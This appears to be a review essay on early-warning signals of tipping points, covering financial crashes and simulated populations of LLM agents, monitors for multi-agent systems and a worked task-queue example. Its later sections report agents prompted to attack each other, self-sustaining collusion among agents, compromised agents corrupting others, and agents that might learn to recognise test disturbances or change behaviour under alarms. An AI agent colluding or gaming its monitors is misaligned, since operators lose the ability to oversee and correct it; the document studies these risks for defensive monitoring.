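According to the review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), much of the related work on the changing shape of financial data studies individual cases in retrospect, and false positives remain a concern. A few recent studies test their indicators on later or different crises.

*Where does the criticality live?* examines seven crashes in Bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts that let traders multiply their bets with borrowed money. When a trader's losses become too large, the exchange automatically sells the position, which can lower the price and force more sales. In October 2025, after the United States announced tariffs on China, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions across cryptocurrencies within hours.

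Before that crash, autocorrelation rose in the balance between aggressive buying and selling in 29 of the 39 combinations of settings, but in the price in only four. This suggested that analysts should watch trading activity instead of prices. Before the crash of August 2024, however, autocorrelation rose in the price in 28 combinations and in the balance of trading in only one. Across all seven crashes, no variable gave a consistent autocorrelation signal. Autocorrelation in the price rose before the five crashes that developed over hours or days, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news.

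The only pattern that preceded every crash with usable data was a fall in the variance of the balance between buying and selling, which is the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. In four of six crashes, this fall was larger than in 95 per cent of the 300 ordinary periods used for comparison. A daily check with that threshold would still give about 18 false alarms a year, while the study covers only seven major crashes in four years. The study reports no such comparison for price autocorrelation, so the false-alarm rate of that signal is unknown.

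A companion paper, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), reports that correlations between cryptocurrencies jumped at the start of six of the seven crashes, and interprets this as a discontinuous transition rather than a critical one. But a fold bifurcation also produces a jump, so the jump alone does not rule out slowing beforehand. The two crashes that followed sudden news are better evidence that a shock can tip a market without a slow approach to the tipping point.

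Three other studies give error rates:

- *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) uses variance and autocorrelation in small investors' trading to predict when the price impact of institutional trading would turn negative. The AUC was between 0.504 and 0.560, close to chance. The 20-day windows were very short, however, with a standard error of about 0.2 for a low autocorrelation.
- *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) counts loops in the shape of market data, which is not a measure of slowing. With a threshold chosen on data from 2003 to 2006, it flagged all ten crisis periods between 2007 and 2010, but also 26 of the 54 others. On the COVID-19 crash of 2020 its AUC was 0.009, so it ranked almost every calm period as more dangerous than the crisis.
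- *ASRI* (2026) describes an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, also unrelated to slowing. It gave a warning before three of four crises, with 109 days of false alarms in five years. A stricter threshold cut these to seven days but caught only two crises.

There are too few crises to tell whether critical slowing down reliably precedes market crashes. The two main studies of stock markets cover only five crises between them, because different indices mostly recorded the same crashes. Even if an indicator had preceded all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Waiting for more crises helps only if markets stay similar enough for the old ones to remain relevant. Choosing well-known collapses also introduces a bias that a larger sample chosen the same way would not remove.

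### When traders hear the warning

Financial markets differ from lakes in that traders react to forecasts of a collapse. Diks and colleagues warn that a public signal could cause the crisis it predicts. If investors sell because they expect a crash, their sales lower the price, and other investors may take the fall as confirmation.

The University of Amsterdam takes the opposite view, that a warning could make the market more robust because banks and pension funds would adjust their behaviour. A bank with several months' warning could borrow less and build up reserves to help it absorb losses. The effect probably depends on how much time people have and whether they can reduce their risk without all selling at once. A confidential warning to a regulator might avoid a panic, but it would leave most investors unable to prepare.

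Historical tests cannot show how well the indicators would work once people act on them, because nobody was doing so when the prices were recorded. Acting on a warning makes its accuracy harder to judge, as it does when a lake's managers respond to one. In a market, a warning that sets off a panic will look correct even if there would have been no crash without it.

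## Populations of AI agents: simulations and what monitoring would need

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and exchanges messages with other agents. These agents may react to a warning as traders do, but researchers can copy a whole population of them, change one condition and run it again, which nobody can do with a market. Researchers appear to have looked for critical slowing down in only one published simulation of such a population.

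### A community that can collapse

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated community called CIVA. In the main experiments, 25 residents, each controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o model, share three factories that together produce at most 25 units of resources a day. Each resident starts with about eight units, needs about one a day and dies without it. Every day the residents exchange messages and can work, explore, use resources to create a new resident, give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack another resident. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

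A factory with n workers produces a share 1/(1 + exp(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity, and the workers divide the output equally. If the three factories had equal capacities and eight workers each, every worker would earn about 0.67 units a day, too little to live on. If all 25 residents worked in a single merged factory, each would earn almost exactly one unit a day. Survival therefore depends heavily on what the residents do together.

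Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or remove one of ten basic human values, taken from a standard list, in the agents. To remove benevolence, for example, the prompt tells an agent to pursue its own advantage and disregard the needs of others. When every agent received this prompt, the population quickly collapsed. Removing tradition instead produced a brief boom, after which the population settled down.

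In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the control parameter, the share of residents who receive a prompt, to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. They did three runs at each level, each starting with 15 residents. When the prompt removed benevolence, outcomes changed abruptly at around 25 per cent. With so few runs and levels, the experiment cannot locate a threshold or distinguish a tipping point from a steep but smooth response.

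### The distance to the threshold

To look for a tipping point more directly, the researchers estimated a drift function, which gives the average change in population by the next day for each population size. If the community gained 0.3 residents on average the day after it had 20, the drift at 20 is 0.3. A curve fitted to these averages crosses zero at the community's equilibria, both stable and unstable.

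The difference between the stable population and the unstable one below it is roughly the number of residents the community can lose and still recover. Zhang and colleagues call this the distance to the fold bifurcation, where the two populations would meet. But it is measured in residents and does not show how much further the control parameter can change before they do.

These runs started with 3 to 33 residents, each with a 50 per cent chance of receiving the prompt. The researchers also calculated the population's lag-1 autocorrelation, using only the runs that did not collapse. The last column of the table gives the corresponding return time, calculated with the usual formula.

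| Community | Distance between equilibria (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied return time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |

The width of the valley (the distance) and its steepness (the autocorrelation) need not change together, but here ranking the four communities by either one gives the same order. This gives some support for using slow recovery to rank communities by how large a shock they can absorb.

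However, the autocorrelations are hard to interpret as recovery rates. Most of the implied return times are as long, or nearly as long, as a whole simulation, which lasted 50 or 100 days. The autocorrelations also don't decay as they would with a single steady recovery rate. With such a rate, the autocorrelation for the community without tradition would still be about 0.68 after nine days, but the measured value turns negative after eight to ten.

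Growth at the start of a run could explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an average population from each record but did not remove the trend. A community that grows from 6 residents to 25 stays below its average for many days and then above it, which produces a high autocorrelation even if nothing disturbs the community. So the differences between communities may partly reflect how fast they grow.

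Population may also be a poor variable to watch. A resident who starts with eight units and earns 0.7 a day can live for almost four weeks, so a failing community could keep all its residents for much of a run, even though its total savings would start to fall on the first day.

### What CIVA leaves untested

Even if the autocorrelations do measure recovery, the study compares communities under fixed conditions after the runs have ended. It leaves out the runs that collapsed, so it cannot test whether autocorrelation rises before a collapse, and it gives no false-alarm rate or lead time. Zhang and colleagues call their use of these ideas an empirical diagnostic and caution that the thresholds depend on the model. They found that the values affected population similarly with a model from Mistral, but the autocorrelations come only from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

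A proper test would change the control parameter slowly during each run, for instance by giving the prompt to one more resident every few weeks, and compare these runs with others in which the parameter stayed fixed. The test would be affordable. The study's 312 runs cost roughly $3,700, or $12 each. At the same rate, a run of 1,000 days with 25 residents would cost about $400, and a hundred runs of each kind would cost about $80,000.

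If the baseline return time is 66 days, though, 1,000 days would cover only about 15 return times. Researchers could make up for this by averaging over many simulated copies of the community, but someone monitoring a real community would have only one to observe.

### Predicting cascades from a single agent

Researchers may not need to detect slowing if they can calculate the threshold. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have already shared the post. The control parameter is the fraction of agents that share the post at the start.

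The researchers first questioned single agents. For each post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share the post when m of the k accounts it followed had done so. The proportion of accounts that had shared the post was not enough to predict the answer. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

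They then put these probabilities into an existing mathematical theory of cascades, which predicted the results of the full simulations well, including the starting fraction at which a cascade took off. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights that started with only 1.6 per cent of the agents jumped to about 73 per cent, while the other three posts spread gradually. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, sometimes by a lot.

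This method gives a threshold in advance, which variance and autocorrelation cannot do. It works here because the agents have no memory and respond only to the post and the two counts, so questioning one agent is enough to find the threshold. Baumann and Starnini note that agents could also respond to their past interactions, assigned personas or incentives, and each of these would need measuring too.

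Critical slowing down could not provide a warning in this simulation. An agent that has shared a post never withdraws it, so the population has no recovery time to measure. The initial sharers also act like a sudden push, and the cascade can be over within a few rounds.

Other simulations give mixed evidence on how predictable agent populations are. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), a committed minority tries to overturn an established convention. As the population grows, the minority size needed comes closer to the theoretical value, and the outcome depends less on chance. But *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that coordination among LLM agents produces many small cascades and a few very large ones. Claims that attract attention early later attract far more, and this effect strengthens as the system grows. The usual formulas would be unreliable in such a system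 because they assume small disturbances.

*World Model Science* (2026) looked for critical behaviour in agents working on long tasks. In 22 experiments, greater stress made errors last longer and spread further, but there was no sharply defined critical regime, and naturally occurring stress had limited predictive power.

### Why people want a warning

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden failures, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid, from slow damage across a society. Either could arise from how agents interact, even if each agent behaves acceptably by itself. The paper describes a 2025 study by Hammond and colleagues as the closest to its own work. That study categorises the risks of multi-agent systems and the factors behind them.

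The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024), which Zhang and colleagues cite. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, while an accumulative one builds up from smaller harms that leave a society less able to withstand the next shock. If risk accumulates this way, ordinary performance measures could look normal while recovery slows. Measuring recovery directly would then be valuable, but only for harms that gradually weaken recovery in a variable someone measures.

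### Monitors that measure something else

Most proposals for monitoring groups of agents look for unusual behaviour or signs of error instead of slowing. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution*, treat the agents as a network and measure its curvature. For two agents i and j, the curvature is

κ = 1 − W/d,

where d is the number of links between them and W is the average distance one would have to move i's pattern of influence to make it match j's. Two directly linked agents with identical patterns have a curvature of 1, which can indicate an echo chamber. If the patterns are three links apart, the curvature is −2, which can indicate that information passes through a fragile bottleneck.

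Luo and colleagues' monitor learns how curvature and the content of messages normally change together, and raises an alarm when its predictions are badly wrong. They tested it on about 4,000 simulated records of 12 to 15 agents, half of which led to harm. The AUC was 0.88 for deliberate attacks and 0.83 for failures caused by ordinary problems such as limited memory, compared with 0.71 and 0.62 for a monitor using only messages. Curvature alone gave false alarms in 32 per cent of healthy periods chosen for their high curvature, compared with 7 per cent for the full method.

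The reported lead times, 10.2 rounds for attacks and 3.4 for ordinary failures, are less informative than they look. The calculation excludes alarms raised before the harmful influence begins, so a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would get the longest possible lead time. Luo and colleagues also measure lead time back from the first openly harmful message, but they report no such messages in the ordinary failures, so it is unclear what the 3.4 rounds refer to.

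*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 measurements of an agent into a health score from 0 to 100 and forecasts the score eight hours ahead. Liu's employer tested the system for 15 days on six agents in production. The best method correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 76.8 per cent of the time, but always predicting a fall would have been right just as often. The average error was only 1.2 points, but the test included just two periods of serious decline, too few to show whether the forecasts can warn of one.

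Liu also suggests that an agent whose score falls below some threshold may be unable to recover, even after the cause of its decline is gone. Such a threshold would be a tipping point, but Liu presents it as a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

Several other monitors look for specific faults:

- Li, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, watch a team of three agents for repeated loops, unstable tools and searches that find little new. In failed runs with a warning, an average of 58 per cent of the computation, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), came after the first warning. Acting on warnings reduced this waste in a pilot with ten tasks.
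- *AgentForesight* (2026) trains a model to read an unfinished record and raise an alarm at the first error that will cause the task to fail. It does this better than several larger models, but by then the error has already happened.
- Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, a 2026 workshop paper, derives thresholds of population size, network density and communication capacity beyond which collusion among agents sustains itself. The same theory describes how one compromised agent can corrupt others, as in an epidemic.

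None of these methods measures slowing, but an epidemic model suggests a way. If each compromised agent corrupts R others on average, and R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent affects about 1/(1 − R) agents in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. A rise in the size and duration of small outbreaks would therefore be a form of critical slowing down, and operators could look for it in their records of contained faults.

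No one appears to have published an analysis of critical slowing down in a deployed population of AI agents. Liu's six agents were in real use, but the health score measures their condition rather than how quickly they recover from a disturbance.

### How well agent populations suit the theory

In some ways, AI agents are much better subjects than lakes or ice sheets. Operators can log every message and action the agents produce. Many agent processes recover from disturbances within seconds or minutes, so a day of data can cover hundreds of return times.

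Operators can also run the same population many times, with and without a growing problem, to measure false alarms and missed transitions. Baumann and Starnini point out that an LLM agent given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a population, which is not always true of people. Operators can apply small, harmless test disturbances too.

The main obstacle may be that conditions in these systems often change abruptly. A company can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. If the new model pushes the population past a threshold, the old records will contain no warning, however detailed they are. A harmless update can also change the autocorrelation, just as a new measuring instrument can, so each new version needs its own baseline.

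Agents that share a model also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. If 100 agents make independent errors with variance 1, the variance of their average is 0.01. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, that variance is about 0.11, or eleven times as large. The variance of the average would therefore rise sharply if a company moved its agents from several models to one, even if recovery did not slow down. Common infrastructure can have a similar effect. During one of the declines that Liu recorded, the scores of several agents fell at almost the same time.

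LLM agents may be particularly prone to fast cascades, which leave little time to respond. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked large populations of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without showing them earlier recommendations. The agents were generally far more likely than people to follow the crowd, and their cascades were less self-correcting.

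It is also unclear which variable to watch. In the experiments on damaged drones, the danger was known to come through the controller, but in a community of agents the critical variable might be trust, savings, shared false beliefs or the length of a queue. Agents can also adapt. They might compensate for a growing problem until they no longer can, learn to recognise test disturbances, or change their behaviour when they see an alarm.

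### An illustration: a shared task queue

The following example uses invented numbers to show what monitoring for slowing might involve in a simple case. It does not model a real system.

Suppose a large group of agents takes tasks from a shared queue. The state variable x is the number of unfinished tasks, and the control parameter a is the number of new tasks per minute. The agents finish tasks at a rate of 0.5x per minute. When a task takes too long, the agent that requested it submits another copy. Longer queues cause longer delays, so copies arrive at a rate of 0.0005x² per minute. The queue then follows

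dx/dt = a − 0.5x + 0.0005x².

It has a fold at 125 new tasks per minute. The table shows how it behaves below that load. The standard deviations assume that tasks arrive, finish and produce copies independently and at random.

| New tasks per minute | Normal queue | Queue beyond which it grows without limit | Return time (minutes) | Standard deviation (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 900 | 2.5 | 11 |
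| 80 | 200 | 800 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 105 | 300 | 700 | 5 | 27 |
| 120 | 400 | 600 | 10 | 45 |

A longer queue is a reason for concern, but it may only mean that there is more work. Without the copies, a load of 120 tasks per minute would produce a queue of 240 tasks, and the return time would be two minutes at any load. Measuring how quickly the queue recovers can therefore distinguish a busy queue from one that is becoming unstable.

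To test recovery, the operator could add 50 harmless tasks with known answers and measure how quickly the excess clears. When the load is 80, this addition is almost three standard deviations, but far too small to push the queue over its threshold. Measuring the remaining excess after one return time in each of 20 tests, half an hour apart, would give the recovery rate to within about 20 per cent. Ten hours of ordinary logs would give it to within about 10 per cent, provided the random disturbances are independent of one another. The operator could rely on the logs from day to day and use the tests to check whether an apparent slowdown is real.

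The baseline should come from the same model version at several loads that the operator knows to be safe. In this example, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line as the load rises, so two measurements are enough to estimate the threshold. But if the rate at 45 tasks per minute is exact and the rate at 80 is off by up to 10 per cent, the estimated threshold could be anywhere from about 109 to 155 tasks per minute. It would be safer to set the alarm at a measured return time, such as five minutes, than at a predicted distance from collapse.

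If the load rises by one task per minute each day, an alarm at 105 tasks per minute leaves 20 days before the fold. If it rises that much every minute, the alarm leaves 20 minutes, which is only four times the return time at that load and too short to measure the slowing reliably.

A sensible response to an alarm would be to limit the copies. Halving the rate at which agents resubmit tasks would cut the return time at a load of 105 from 5 minutes to 2.6 and raise the threshold to 250. This does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the operator could tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Waiting could do much more harm, because once the queue exceeds 1,000 tasks, copies arrive faster than the agents finish work, even if the operator refuses every new task. The operator could then recover only by deleting copies or stopping agents from making them.

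An overnight update could push the system past its tipping point without any warning from earlier measurements of recovery. Suppose the load is 85 and the return time is a healthy 3.5 minutes. A new model then makes the agents a fifth slower, which lowers the threshold from 125 to 80. The queue immediately starts to grow out of control, and after about 48 minutes it is too long to clear by refusing new tasks. Running the new model on a copy of the system with the previous day's tasks would have revealed the problem.
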